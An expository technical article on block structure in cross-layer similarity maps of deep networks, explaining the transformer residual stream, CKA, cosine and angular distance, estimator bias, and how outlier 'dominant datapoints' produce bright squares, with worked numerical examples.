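# Block structure in cross-layer similarity and the redundancy of deep transformer layers

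## Layers, the residual stream and the cross-layer similarity map

A deep neural network transforms its input through a series of layers. The intermediate result after each layer is a long list of numbers called the internal state. Comparing these states for every pair of layers gives a grid called the cross-layer similarity map, where a bright cell means that two layers have similar states. In many deep networks, the bright cells form large squares along the diagonal. Each square represents a run of consecutive layers whose states are all nearly alike. This pattern is called block structure.

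The bright squares suggest that the layers inside them may contribute little. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) built image classifiers of increasing depth by repeating layers, and in the deepest one more than half of the network had states very similar to those of the last layer. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) deleted whole layers from Llama-2-70B, a language model that Meta released in 2023. They could delete up to roughly half of them before the model's score collapsed on MMLU, a test made up largely of knowledge questions. Concluding from these two findings that the layers in a bright square do nothing takes several steps, and evidence for one step is often weak evidence for the next.

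### The transformer layer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector from a learned table. Each layer then adds something to each token's vector, keeping its width the same. This running vector is called the residual stream, and its value at a given depth is called the state. In Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba, the state is a vector of 3,584 numbers and there are 28 layers.

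A layer has two parts, called sublayers. The attention sublayer passes information between tokens. For each token, it computes weights over that token and the ones before it, then uses them to take a weighted sum of vectors derived from their states. Several attention heads do this in parallel with different learned parameters, and the sublayer adds up their outputs. The feed-forward sublayer, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's state by a matrix to get a much wider vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original width. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, that attention mainly routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform features and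 retrieve facts.

Write x(l) for the state that enters layer l. The layer then does the following:

x(l+1) = x(l) + f(x(l))

Here f stands for everything the layer computes, the attention output plus the MLP output. Every layer has its own weights, so f differs from layer to layer. The term f(x(l)) is the layer's update. It equals x(l+1) − x(l), which is how Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, define a layer's contribution to the residual stream. Applying the equation twice gives x(2) = x(0) + f(x(0)) + f(x(1)), and carrying on to the end of a network with L layers gives

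x(L) = x(0) + f(x(0)) + f(x(1)) + … + f(x(L−1))

The final state is the embedding plus the sum of all the updates. One last matrix turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard function, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. Because that matrix is linear, the scores split into a sum as well. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out this decomposition, with one term for each attention head, one for each MLP and one for the embedding. (It holds exactly only if one treats the final normalisation as a fixed rescaling.)

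The state entering layer 21 differs from the state entering layer 20 by a single term in the sum, so the architecture gives neighbouring states much in common regardless of what the layers have learned. Deleting a layer removes its own term and also changes the input to every later layer, because each layer computes its update from a state that the earlier updates have built. The terms are therefore not independent. If they were independent and numerous, removing a few should hardly change the total, as Gromov and colleagues observe.

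Most current models use pre-normalisation, in which each sublayer rescales a copy of the state to a standard size, computes with that copy, and adds its output to the original state. Because nothing resets the size of the residual stream between layers, that size can grow with depth.

Gromov et al. and Csordás et al. use the index l for the state that enters layer l, as above, whereas Barez et al. and Ferrando et al. use it for the state that leaves layer l. Because of this difference alone, two figures for the same model can be off by one.

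### Making and reading a similarity map

To make a cross-layer similarity map, researchers run a fixed set of inputs through the model and store each layer's states as a matrix, with a row for each input and a column for each dimension. They then score the similarity of every pair of matrices and plot the scores as a coloured grid. The inputs must be the same for every layer and in the same order, because the scores compare how two layers represent the same inputs.

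*Beyond Adjacent Layers* (Usama and Jung, 2026) computes cross-layer similarity maps for thirteen language models. Usama and Jung took 512 passages of 128 tokens from C4, a large collection of web text, and averaged each layer's output states over the tokens of each passage. For Qwen2.5-7B, this produces 28 matrices, each with 512 rows and 3,584 columns, and a map of 28 by 28 cells. Their main score for studying the maps is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similarly two layers arrange the inputs relative to one another. Gromov and colleagues use the last token's state instead of an average, reasoning that in this kind of model it is the only state that depends on the whole text.

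The choice of text seems to have little effect on a model's similarity map. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) compared several language models on several datasets and found that a given model's map looked much the same on different data, while different models had distinctive maps even on the same data.

A map is symmetric, and the cells on its diagonal always have the maximum score because they compare a layer with itself. The useful information is in how the brightness decreases away from the diagonal.

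A bright band along the diagonal that fades with distance means that each layer changes the state a little and the changes add up, so nearby layers have similar states but distant layers do not. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) reports that in two twelve-layer image transformers, the average correlation between the states of adjacent layers was 0.81 in the smaller model and 0.84 in the larger, but dropped to nearly zero between early and late layers. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same general shape in a language model that fills in masked tokens over repeated passes instead of writing from left to right.

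A bright square is a stronger pattern because every layer in the run resembles every other, including the first and the last. By the chosen score, then, even the combined updates have not changed the state much. *CAST* (2025) reports maps of language models with early, middle and late squares separated by clear boundaries, and interprets the squares as three phases that perform fundamentally different operations. The boundaries are good evidence that the states change quickly there, but much weaker evidence about which operations the layers on either side perform, because the map only compares states.

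A dark last row and column mean that the final layer's output is unlike the state at any other depth. In the smaller of the two image transformers, the last layer's output had a correlation below 0.10 with the outputs of the first four layers. Gromov and colleagues found something similar in most of the language models they tested, where the input to any run of layers that includes the last one is far from its output.

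A cell's brightness also depends on the similarity score used. For that same small image transformer, the correlation between the embedding and the final normalised output was 0.05, while their CKA was 0.58. Readers who saw only the correlation map could form a quite different idea of how much the network changes its input from those who saw only the CKA map.

The size of the squares varies widely between models. Usama and Jung count the pairs of layers with a CKA of 0.8 or more. SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-4B both have 36 layers, which makes 630 possible pairs. In SmolLM3-3B, 590 pairs pass this threshold, so almost the whole map is one bright square. In Qwen3-4B, 146 do. The paper emphasizes the ratio of similar non-adjacent pairs to similar adjacent ones, which ranges from 3.6 to 15.9. This ratio partly reflects how many pairs of each kind exist. A 36-layer model has 595 non-adjacent pairs and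 35 adjacent ones, so a map that was bright everywhere would have a ratio of 17. The share of non-adjacent pairs above the threshold is easier to interpret, and it is 93% for SmolLM3-3B and 19% for Qwen3-4B.

"Block" has at least four meanings in this literature. It can mean a transformer layer, one sublayer ("attention block"), a set of consecutive layers that someone deletes together, or a bright square on a similarity map. Here it means only a bright square, except in the name of the measure Block Influence. A layer is one attention sublayer followed by one MLP sublayer, and a run of layers is any set of consecutive layers. Later or deeper layers are those nearer the output.

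### Perplexity, MMLU and GSM8K

Judging whether a layer matters requires some measure of how well the model works with and without it. The most direct one uses the task that language models train on, predicting the next token. Given a text, the model assigns a probability p to each token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln p over the text, and perplexity is the exponential of that average:

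perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

If a model gave every correct token a probability of 1/8, its perplexity would be 8, the same as for a blind choice among eight equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, and a model that spread its probability evenly over the vocabulary would have one equal to the vocabulary's size. Lower perplexity is better. Usama and Jung's thirteen intact models range from 5.12 to 13.17 on WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia articles. Comparisons between models need care because models divide text into tokens differently and have vocabularies of different sizes. Gromov and colleagues partly correct for this by dividing the loss by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, so that a value of 1 corresponds to uniform guessing.

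Benchmarks measure how well a model answers questions. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test of world knowledge and problem solving with four options per question. Random guessing scores 25% on average, so a model that falls to 25% has lost all the ability the test can detect. Llama-2-70B, with all its layers, scores about 69%. Accuracy depends only on which option the model ranks first. The probabilities it assigns can get considerably worse without changing the top option, so a model can keep its MMLU score while its perplexity rises.

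GSM8K is a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Gromov and colleagues have the model write out its working and check the final answer from a single attempt. There are no answer options, so the chance level is close to zero, and a mistake at any point in the working can make the answer wrong. The two benchmarks therefore test a damaged model in quite different ways, and a claim that some layers are dispensable is hard to interpret without knowing which benchmark it is based on.

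### Four claims about a layer

Discussions of redundancy in deep networks tend to slide between four claims:

- Similar states: two layers have states that are close to each other, according to a given score, on the same inputs.
- Small update: what a layer adds to the residual stream is small compared with the state already there.
- Removable: the model performs about as well on a given test after someone deletes the layer.
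- Useless: the layer computes nothing that improves the model's output on any input.

Successive layers can produce very similar states even when their updates have nothing in common, so similarity alone does not show that a layer is useless. If a state has length 100 and two successive layers each add a vector of length 10, at right angles to the state and to each other, the states after the two layers have a cosine similarity of 0.995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. This similarity comes almost entirely from the original state, which both contain. It therefore seems mistaken to treat CKA as a measure of "functional equivalence" between layers, as Usama and Jung do, because their matrices hold the accumulated states, and each layer's separate contribution is a small part of them. *Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026) more cautiously holds that high similarity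 need not mean that two layers repeat the same computation, and does not guarantee that either is safe to remove.

The size of a layer's update also doesn't determine how similar the states before and after it can be under CKA, and small updates can add up to a large change. Thirty small updates in the same direction move the state a long way, which produces a diagonal band in the map instead of a square. Conversely, a layer that doubled the length of every state would make an update as large as the state itself, but the CKA score between its input and output would be 1 because uniform scaling doesn't affect CKA.

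Removing a layer can damage the model even when the layer makes only a small update. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) finds that how much a layer changes the direction of the state is often only weakly or moderately correlated with how much damage its removal does, depending on the model. Its explanation is that later layers can amplify a slight change until it has a large effect on the output.

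The largest inference is from removable to useless, because whether a layer is removable always depends on the test. Half the layers of Llama-2-70B may be unnecessary for answering MMLU's four-choice questions but necessary for something MMLU does not measure.

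## Measuring the similarity of two layers: CKA, cosine similarity and angular distance

Correlation and CKA gave very different scores for the same two states of the small image transformer described above. Such gaps can occur because similarity scores compare different things. Cosine similarity and angular distance directly compare an input's states at two layers, and researchers then average over inputs. CKA compares how the two layers arrange a whole set of inputs relative to one another, so it can be high even when every state has changed direction.

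### Cosine similarity and angular distance

The cosine similarity of two state vectors x and y is

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here x · y is the inner product, which multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖x‖ is the length of x. The cosine runs from 1 for vectors that point the same way to −1 for opposite ones. Angular distance, the measure that Gromov and colleagues use, turns the cosine back into an angle in radians and divides it by π:

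d(x, y) = arccos(cos(x, y)) / π

Angular distance is 0 for vectors in the same direction, 0.5 for perpendicular vectors and 1 for opposite ones. For a single pair of vectors, it carries the same information as cosine similarity, because a smaller angle always means a larger cosine. But near 1, the cosine changes very slowly with the angle. Cosines of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 correspond to angles of about 26, 8 and 2.6 degrees, or angular distances of 0.144, 0.045 and 0.014. Neighbouring layers in a language model often have cosines just below 1, and angular distance makes the differences between them easier to see.

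Both measures require the two layers to have the same width and the same coordinates, as they do in a transformer's residual stream.

### Centred kernel alignment

CKA starts from two matrices, X and Y, which hold the two layers' states for the same n inputs. The layers may have different widths. The calculation has three steps.

The first is to centre the activations by subtracting a layer's average state from every state in it, which leaves only how each input differs from the average. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (2012) showed how much this step matters by testing alignment scores as predictors of a learning method's accuracy. The centred score was the better predictor on every dataset, and on one classification task the uncentred score was negatively correlated with accuracy.

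The next step is to compute the Gram matrix of each layer, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Each is an n-by-n matrix whose entry (i, j) is the inner product of the centred states of inputs i and j. The entry is large and positive if the two inputs differ from the average in the same direction, and negative if they differ in opposite directions. The matrix has no axis for the layer's dimensions, so the two layers can have different widths.

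The last step is to compare the two tables by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. Divided by (n − 1)², this sum is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which statisticians originally proposed for testing whether two sets of variables are independent. CKA normalises it:

CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

The factor (n − 1)² cancels. CKA is therefore itself a cosine similarity, taken between two Gram matrices written out as long vectors. Kornblith and colleagues also give an equivalent form that works with dimensions instead of inputs:

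CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

In this formula, ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and X and Y are centred. The numerator is the sum of the squared covariances between every dimension of one layer and every dimension of the other, up to a constant factor that cancels. This form needs less memory when there are more inputs than dimensions.

This version of CKA is called linear CKA. Other versions fill the Gram matrices with a different measure of similarity between inputs, or kernel. The usual alternative is the RBF kernel, which decreases with the distance between two states at a rate set by a bandwidth σ. Kornblith and colleagues found that the two kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, and nearly all later work uses the linear one.

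A third way of writing linear CKA explains much of its behaviour. The principal components of a layer are the directions along which its centred states vary most, in decreasing order. For component i, let uᵢ be the list of the inputs' positions along that direction, scaled to length 1, and let λᵢ be proportional to the variance along it. Marking the second layer's quantities with a prime,

CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ λ′ⱼ (uᵢ · u′ⱼ)² / (√(Σᵢ λᵢ²) · √(Σⱼ λ′ⱼ²))

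CKA is a weighted sum of the squared alignments between the components of one layer and those of the other, where each weight is a product of the two components' variances. Suppose two layers each have one component with 90% of the variance and another with 10%. If the large components match perfectly and the small ones have nothing in common, CKA falls only from 1 to 81/82, or 0.988, even though a tenth of the variance is completely different. As the largest component's share approaches 100% in both layers, CKA approaches the squared alignment of the two largest components, (u₁ · u′₁)².

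Low-variance components of a layer's states can still matter to the network. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier experiments in which Ding and others removed such components. CKA barely changed, even where the removal made a simple classifier considerably less accurate at predicting the answer from the states.

### What leaves each score unchanged

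A score is invariant to a change in the states if the change leaves the score the same. The table shows what happens to each score when the states of only one of the two layers change. "Changes" means that the score generally changes, though it stays the same in special cases.

| Change to one layer's states | Cosine similarity, angular distance | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all states by the same positive number | Unchanged | Unchanged |
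| Multiply each input's state by its own positive number | Unchanged | Changes |
| Add the same vector to every state | Changes | Unchanged |
| Rotate all states together, or reorder the dimensions | Changes | Unchanged |
| Stretch some directions more than others | Changes | Changes |

Kornblith and colleagues chose CKA's invariances so that it could compare separately trained networks, in which the order of the dimensions is arbitrary and should not affect the score. Earlier measures based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA) were unaffected by any invertible linear transformation, including stretching. Kornblith and colleagues prove that such a measure is useless when a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, because it gives the same score to all layers whose states are linearly independent. This is common for language models, as in Usama and Jung's map of Qwen2.5-7B.

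### Two examples with four inputs

Suppose layer A gives four inputs the states (10, 1), (10, 1), (10, −1) and (10, −1), and layer B gives the same inputs (10, 1), (10, −1), (10, 1) and (10, −1). The cosine is 1 for inputs 1 and 4, whose states are identical in both layers, and 99/101 = 0.98 for inputs 2 and 3. The mean is 0.99. (The mean angular distance is 0.032. Converting the mean cosine into an angular distance gives 0.045, so it matters whether one averages before or after the conversion.)

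Centring removes the 10, which all the states share, and leaves 1, 1, −1, −1 in layer A and 1, −1, 1, −1 in layer B. Their inner product is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, so CKA is 0. Layer A groups input 1 with input 2, while layer B groups it with input 3, and knowing an input's group in one layer doesn't help in guessing its group in the other. Without centring, the same calculation would give 0.9999.

We would also expect a mean cosine of 0.99 if we paired the states of layer A with randomly chosen states of layer B. The value reflects the component that all inputs share and contains no information about how the layers process particular inputs.

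Suppose layer A has the states (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and layer B has the same states rotated by 90 degrees: (−1, 1), (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). Every state is perpendicular to its counterpart, so the mean cosine is 0 and the angular distance is 0.5. But rotation preserves all inner products between inputs, so the two Gram matrices are identical and CKA is 1.

A bright cell on a similarity map therefore means only that the two layers are similar by the measure used for that map. Cosine similarity can be high because of something all inputs share, and CKA can be high even when every state has changed direction.

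The difference matters in a transformer because each layer's weights read particular directions of the residual stream. If a layer only rotated every state by 90 degrees, the CKA between its input and output would be 1, but deleting it would give the next layer states pointing in directions it was not trained on. Cosine-based scores, such as Block Influence, would fully reflect the rotation. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) also notes that high CKA shows only that the geometry of the inputs is similar before and after a layer, not that the layer passes its input on unchanged. The paper still takes high CKA among late layers as evidence that they refine the features little. This seems too strong because CKA weights components by variance, so a refinement confined to low-variance components would barely affect it.

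### Choices that change a map

Researchers can give every token its own row in the matrix instead of using the last token's state or an average over each text. The choice matters most when a few tokens have very large states. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) reports that the norm ratio for the position-0 token in Llama-3.1-8B peaks at about 310. If a 512-token text had a row for every token and one state were 310 times as long as the others, that token would contribute 1/512 of the mean cosine but almost entirely determine the CKA score, because squared entries of the Gram matrix grow with the fourth power of a state's length.

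Averaging over tokens reduces the problem but does not remove it. If the position-0 token is the same marker in every text, its state is also the same, and centring would cancel its contribution to the average if all texts were equally long. When lengths differ, its share of the average varies, so the averaged states could partly encode text length.

Gahtan and colleagues tested how much this matters by rescaling every token's state to length 1 before averaging. They summarized each CKA map by its effective depth, a number that is lower when the layers are more alike. The effect of rescaling depended on the model. It lowered the effective depth from 2.29 to about 1.29 for Google's Gemma-3-12B but left it at about 1.14 for the open model OLMo-2-7B.

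**Number of inputs.** The standard CKA estimator is biased upwards when there are few inputs relative to dimensions. The bias comes from the diagonal of the Gram matrices, which holds each input's inner product with itself. These entries are never negative, in any layer, so they contribute to the score even if the layers have nothing else in common. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote an approximation for unrelated random matrices. When both layers have p dimensions and there are n inputs, it reduces to

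CKA ≈ p / (p + n + 1)

With 10,000 inputs and 1,024 dimensions, this gives 0.093, the value Gahtan and colleagues measured on independent random states. With 512 inputs and 3,584 dimensions, the sizes in Usama and Jung's map of Qwen2.5-7B, it gives 0.87, which is above their threshold of 0.8 for similar layers.

The 0.87 is a worst case because it assumes that the states vary equally in all directions. States in trained networks vary mostly along far fewer directions, which lowers the bias. The bias was below 0.87 in at least one of Usama and Jung's models, Qwen3-4B, where most pairs of layers scored below 0.8. Still, a map made from a few hundred inputs should come with a corrected score or a control.

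The correction leaves out the diagonal. Writing K̃ and L̃ for the Gram matrices with zeros on the diagonal, and **1** for a column of ones, the unbiased estimator of HSIC is

HSIC₁ = [tr(K̃L̃) + (**1**ᵀK̃**1**)(**1**ᵀL̃**1**) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 · **1**ᵀK̃L̃**1** / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Using HSIC₁ in place of HSIC gives debiased CKA, which can range from −1 to 1. "Unbiased" describes the average of HSIC₁ over many samples, and a single small sample can be far off. For the four inputs with the shared 10, the debiased score is −0.5, compared with 0 from the standard estimator.

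The number of inputs needed for a stable CKA value depends on the kernel as well as the layer's width. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared image models and found that most versions of CKA stabilized at 10,000 images, while CKA with a narrow-bandwidth RBF kernel needed 30,000.

**Minibatches.** Computing CKA directly requires holding the states of the entire dataset in memory. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, avoid this by splitting the data into batches of 256 inputs, computing HSIC₁ on each, and averaging the numerator and the two terms of the denominator separately before taking the ratio. They go through the test set ten times with different batches. The result converges to the value for the whole dataset only because HSIC₁ is an unbiased estimator. The standard estimator's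 bias would depend on the batch size, and unrelated random states of 3,584 dimensions would score about 0.93 in batches of 256.

**Colours.** A heatmap's appearance also depends on how it maps scores to colours. Some maps rescale each row so that its values span the full colour range. A row of angular distances from 0.05 to 0.06 then spans the same colours as one from 0.05 to 0.45. Such a map shows which layers are most similar within each row, but readers cannot compare brightness between rows or read off how similar any two layers are. Scales can also differ between neighbouring panels. In one figure by Davari and colleagues, some colour bars run from 0 to 1 and others from 0.3 to 1.

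### How reliable is CKA?

The main evidence for CKA is a matching test. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers with the same ten-layer architecture from different random seeds. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another. A good measure should pick the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA did so 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and at most 15.1% for the measures based on CCA. HSIC without the normalisation scored only 22.2%, so much of CKA's accuracy depends on the normalisation. Cosine similarity is useless in this test because separately trained networks do not share coordinates.

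The test is less informative on transformers. When Kornblith and colleagues repeated it on the twelve sublayers of a transformer's encoder, all the measures did reasonably well, with RBF CKA and one version of CCA doing slightly better than the rest. The test also matches corresponding layers in different networks, whereas similarity maps compare different layers of the same network, so it doesn't establish how high a score must be before two of those layers count as doing the same thing.

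Davari and colleagues made the most detailed case for caution. They prove that moving a subset of the inputs far enough in one direction, while leaving the others where they are, can lower the CKA between the original and the altered states almost to zero. If ρ is the fraction that stays in place (at most one half, though the result extends to larger fractions), then in the limit of a very large shift CKA tends to

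[ρ / (1 − ρ)] · [‖mean of the unmoved states‖² / mean of ‖x‖² over all states] · √D

where D measures how many directions the original states effectively vary in. The direction of the shift doesn't appear in the formula. Moving a single input is a special case, in which the first factor is roughly one divided by the number of inputs.

Davari and colleagues tested this on the last hidden layer of a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They shifted the states for one class of images away from the others without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and shifted states fell quickly to about 0, even though a single linear classifier could still classify both sets with over 90% accuracy. Shifting the state for just one image out of 10,000 also lowered CKA, but only when the shift was large.

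They then took a trained network with 85.9% accuracy and trained it further to match a target similarity map while keeping its outputs the same. Accuracy was 85.5% when the layers were all highly similar and 85.4% when they were as dissimilar as possible. They also produced maps in the shape of a carrot and a Christmas tree, with accuracies of at least 85.3%. In wide networks, the same procedure removed the block structure with little effect on performance.

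These results show that a network's accuracy puts few constraints on its similarity map. They are weaker evidence that the map misdescribes the states, because the extra training did change the states. When Davari and colleagues examined the network they had trained to have similar layers, they found part of a single class far away from all the other images. The CKA values reflected a real change in geometry, though that change made almost no difference to the output. Davari and colleagues say they do not mean to cast doubt on linear CKA or the work that uses it, since some of these changes need not occur in practice. They advise using several measures and saying which kind of similarity each one captures.

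They also relay an objection from Williams and others that CKA scores do not behave like distances. If the Gram matrices of three layers lie at angles of 0, 30 and 60 degrees, each neighbouring pair has a CKA of 0.87, but the outer pair has a CKA of only 0.5. High scores between neighbours therefore do not guarantee that the first and last layers of a run are similar. Using the angle instead of its cosine solves this formal problem, both for CKA and for single vectors.

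Debiased CKA answers the objection about small samples more completely. Murphy and colleagues compared two image networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures, then shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures. Standard CKA was only slightly lower for the shuffled brain scans than for the real ones, and for magnetic recordings of brain activity it was the same. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled data and small but positive for the real scans, so it removed a similarity that had nothing to do with the pictures. Shuffling is also an easy control to add to any similarity map. A later paper, *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025), shows that the correction is incomplete when researchers observe only some of a system's neurons. This limitation is serious for brain recordings but minor for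 language models, where researchers can record every dimension.

With enough inputs, the choice of CKA estimator makes very little difference. Gahtan and colleagues computed effective depth, as a fraction of the number of layers, for seven language models, and the standard and unbiased versions of CKA differed by at most 0.002. Cosine similarity gave somewhat higher values. They report that it left the order of the models unchanged, but in their results Qwen3.5-9B has the third-highest value by CKA and the lowest by cosine similarity, although the differences among the larger models are small. By all three measures, the layers of these models have very similar states overall.

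Linear CKA is sensitive to outliers even with a corrected estimator, and this can shape maps that nobody has manipulated. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced the bright squares in the maps of image networks to a small group of inputs with unusually large states. The squares were stronger with the linear kernel than with RBF and cosine kernels, so part of what stands out on a standard CKA map is due to the measure.

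## Block structure and its cause in image networks

The idea of block structure comes from papers published between 2019 and 2022 about image classifiers that are small by today's standards. This work is still useful because researchers could retrain such small networks many times, which helped them trace the bright squares to a small group of images with very large states. For the remaining images, the layers inside a square were not unusually similar.

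### Where the idea comes from

Kornblith and colleagues reported an early example in convolutional networks, which process an image by sliding small learned filters across it. They trained a ten-layer network on CIFAR-10 and deeper versions that repeated its layers 2, 4 and 8 times. Doubling the depth raised average accuracy from 93.9% to 94.8%, but accuracy fell to 93.7% at four times the depth and 91.3% at eight times.

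They trained a linear probe on each layer to check whether the many layers that resembled the last one in the deepest network still improved anything. A linear probe is a simple classifier, used here to predict the image's class from a layer's states, and its accuracy shows how easily the class can be read from that layer. Probe accuracy kept rising with depth in the shallower networks, but in the deepest one it stopped rising less than halfway through.

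That network was worse than the one it was built from, so its bright square could have been a symptom of failed training. Kornblith and colleagues called the square a pathology and did not find one in a 62-layer ResNet, whose map had only a fine grid pattern. A ResNet is a convolutional network made of residual units, each of which passes its input through a few layers and adds the result to that input, much as a transformer layer adds its update to the residual stream. (Papers on ResNets usually call a unit a "block", which is unrelated to block structure.) The grid appeared because the states just after each addition resembled one another more than they resembled the states inside the units.

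In 2020, Nguyen and colleagues made maps for ResNets of different depths and widths, all trained on CIFAR-10. Width is the number of filters in each layer. Small networks again showed only the grid. As the networks became deeper or wider, a large bright square appeared, which they named block structure. It was mostly in the last two of the networks' three stages, where a stage is a group of layers that work at the same image resolution. The maps have a row for every intermediate result, including those inside the units, and each of these counts as a layer from here on. The map of ResNet-164, which has 164 layers by the usual count, has at least 500 rows.

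The networks with block structure were accurate. ResNet-164 reached 94.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.5% for ResNet-32, so a bright square in the similarity heatmap no longer meant that training had failed.

Nguyen and colleagues found block structure in every training run of the large networks they examined, though its size and position varied. It also appeared in wide networks trained without residual connections. The sum that residual connections carry forward therefore cannot fully explain block structure, at least in image networks.

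Block structure depended on the amount of training data as well as the size of the network. When Nguyen and colleagues trained the same architecture on only part of CIFAR-10, block structure appeared in narrower and shallower networks than it did with the full dataset. On CIFAR-100, which has as many training images but a hundred classes instead of ten, it appeared only at greater depths. Block structure thus seems to depend on a network's capacity relative to its data and task rather than on its absolute size.

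### One component carried through many layers

CKA gives most weight to the principal components with the most variance, and Nguyen and colleagues used this to find out what the layers in a block have in common.

In these layers, the first principal component accounts for most of the variance between images. This component is nearly the same throughout the block, so an image that lies far out along it at one layer also lies far out at the others. CKA between two such layers is close to the squared alignment of their first components, and the other components have almost no effect on it. That alignment is close to 1 for any two layers in the run, including the first and the last, so the whole square is bright.

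Two checks support this account. A map showing only the alignment of the first components had nearly the same bright square as the CKA map. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the first component from every layer's states and computed CKA again, the square almost vanished. Removing it hardly changed the maps of smaller networks, where the first component explains little of the variance.

Two networks with the same architecture but different random seeds both had a block, but the states inside the two blocks were very different. Layers outside the blocks matched fairly well between the networks. Each training run produced a different dominant component, which is surprising because a component that dominates so many layers ought to reflect something important about the images.

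### Dominant datapoints

In a 2022 follow-up, Nguyen and colleagues resolved this by measuring how far each test image lies along the first component. Most images had small values, but a separate group, which they call dominant datapoints, had values orders of magnitude above the median. In one ResNet-164, the same kind of image dominated at layers 250 and 500, which explains why the layers of a block share their first component. Networks without block structure had no such group, and the images furthest along the first component differed from layer to layer.

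The dominant images within each network looked alike. In one training run of ResNet-164 they all had blue backgrounds, and in another they all had white ones. In networks trained on Patch Camelyon, a set of microscope images of tissue, they had clear pink backgrounds or large dark spots. The shared feature depended on the random seed, so the first component differed between networks, even though it reflected a real feature of the data in each.

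These images dominate because their states are very large. In the layers of the block, a dominant image's state was much longer than the median, and its length was closely related to its position along the first component. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether background colour was responsible by filling a whole image with the colour of a dominant image's top left pixel. In the network with blue dominant images, plain blue produced even larger states than the original photographs, while plain white produced much smaller ones. In the network with white dominant images, the result was reversed. Plain green had no strong effect in either network. This is good evidence that colour alone can produce the large states.

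The most direct test was to leave the dominant images out when computing the map. Without the top 10%, the block disappeared in all three training runs of ResNet-164 that Nguyen and colleagues examined. In one run, leaving out the top 1%, about 100 of the 10,000 test images, was enough. The networks had not changed, so a bright square depends on the inputs as well as the layers, and a few inputs can determine whether it appears.

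Changing the whole dataset can also change the map. The squares remained when Nguyen and colleagues ran CIFAR-10 networks on corrupted versions of the same images or on CIFAR-100, but the maps for the tissue images were quite different.

The squares appeared with every kernel tested, and leaving out the dominant images removed them each time. A cosine kernel ignores the length of the states, but the dominant images also share a distinct direction, so the kernel splits the images into two groups, with high similarity within each group and low similarity between them. Any two layers that make the same split will look alike. The RBF kernel treats each dominant image as far from everything else, including the other dominant images, because their lengths differ.

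### A worked example with one outlier

A single outlier can give two unrelated layers a CKA close to 1. In the earlier example with a CKA of 0, the four inputs had centred values a = (1, 1, −1, −1) in layer A and b = (1, −1, 1, −1) in layer B.

We can add a second dimension to both layers, on which the four inputs have the value 0, and a fifth input with the value 0 on the first dimension and 10 on the second. The first dimension still has a mean of 0. The second has a mean of 2, so centring changes its values to −2, −2, −2, −2 and 8. The squares of the centred values add up to 4 on the first dimension and 80 on the second, so the second dimension has 80/84, or 95%, of the variance in each layer.

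In the form of CKA that works with dimensions, only the second dimension paired with itself contributes to the numerator, and it gives 80² = 6,400. The denominator is 4² + 80² = 6,416 for these layers, so

CKA = 6,400 / 6,416 = 0.998

The two layers' states for the first four inputs are still completely dissimilar. Removing either the fifth input or the first principal component brings CKA back to 0. The fifth input raises the mean cosine similarity between an input's two states much less, from 0 to 0.2, because that average weights every input equally.

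The outlier does not have to be very large. If it were 5 instead of 10, CKA would be 0.96, and if it were 2, CKA would be 0.39.

This calculation uses the standard estimator of CKA. Nguyen and colleagues used the debiased estimator, which drops each input's inner product with itself. The outlier's only nonzero inner product here is with itself, so adding it to the first four inputs leaves their debiased score at −0.5. But adding a second, similar outlier raises the score to 0.999, because the two outliers have a large inner product with each other in both layers. Dominant images come in groups whose activations point the same way, so debiasing does not remove their effect. In batches of 128 images, Nguyen and colleagues found 14 dominant images for a very wide ResNet-38 and 2 for a ResNet-164.

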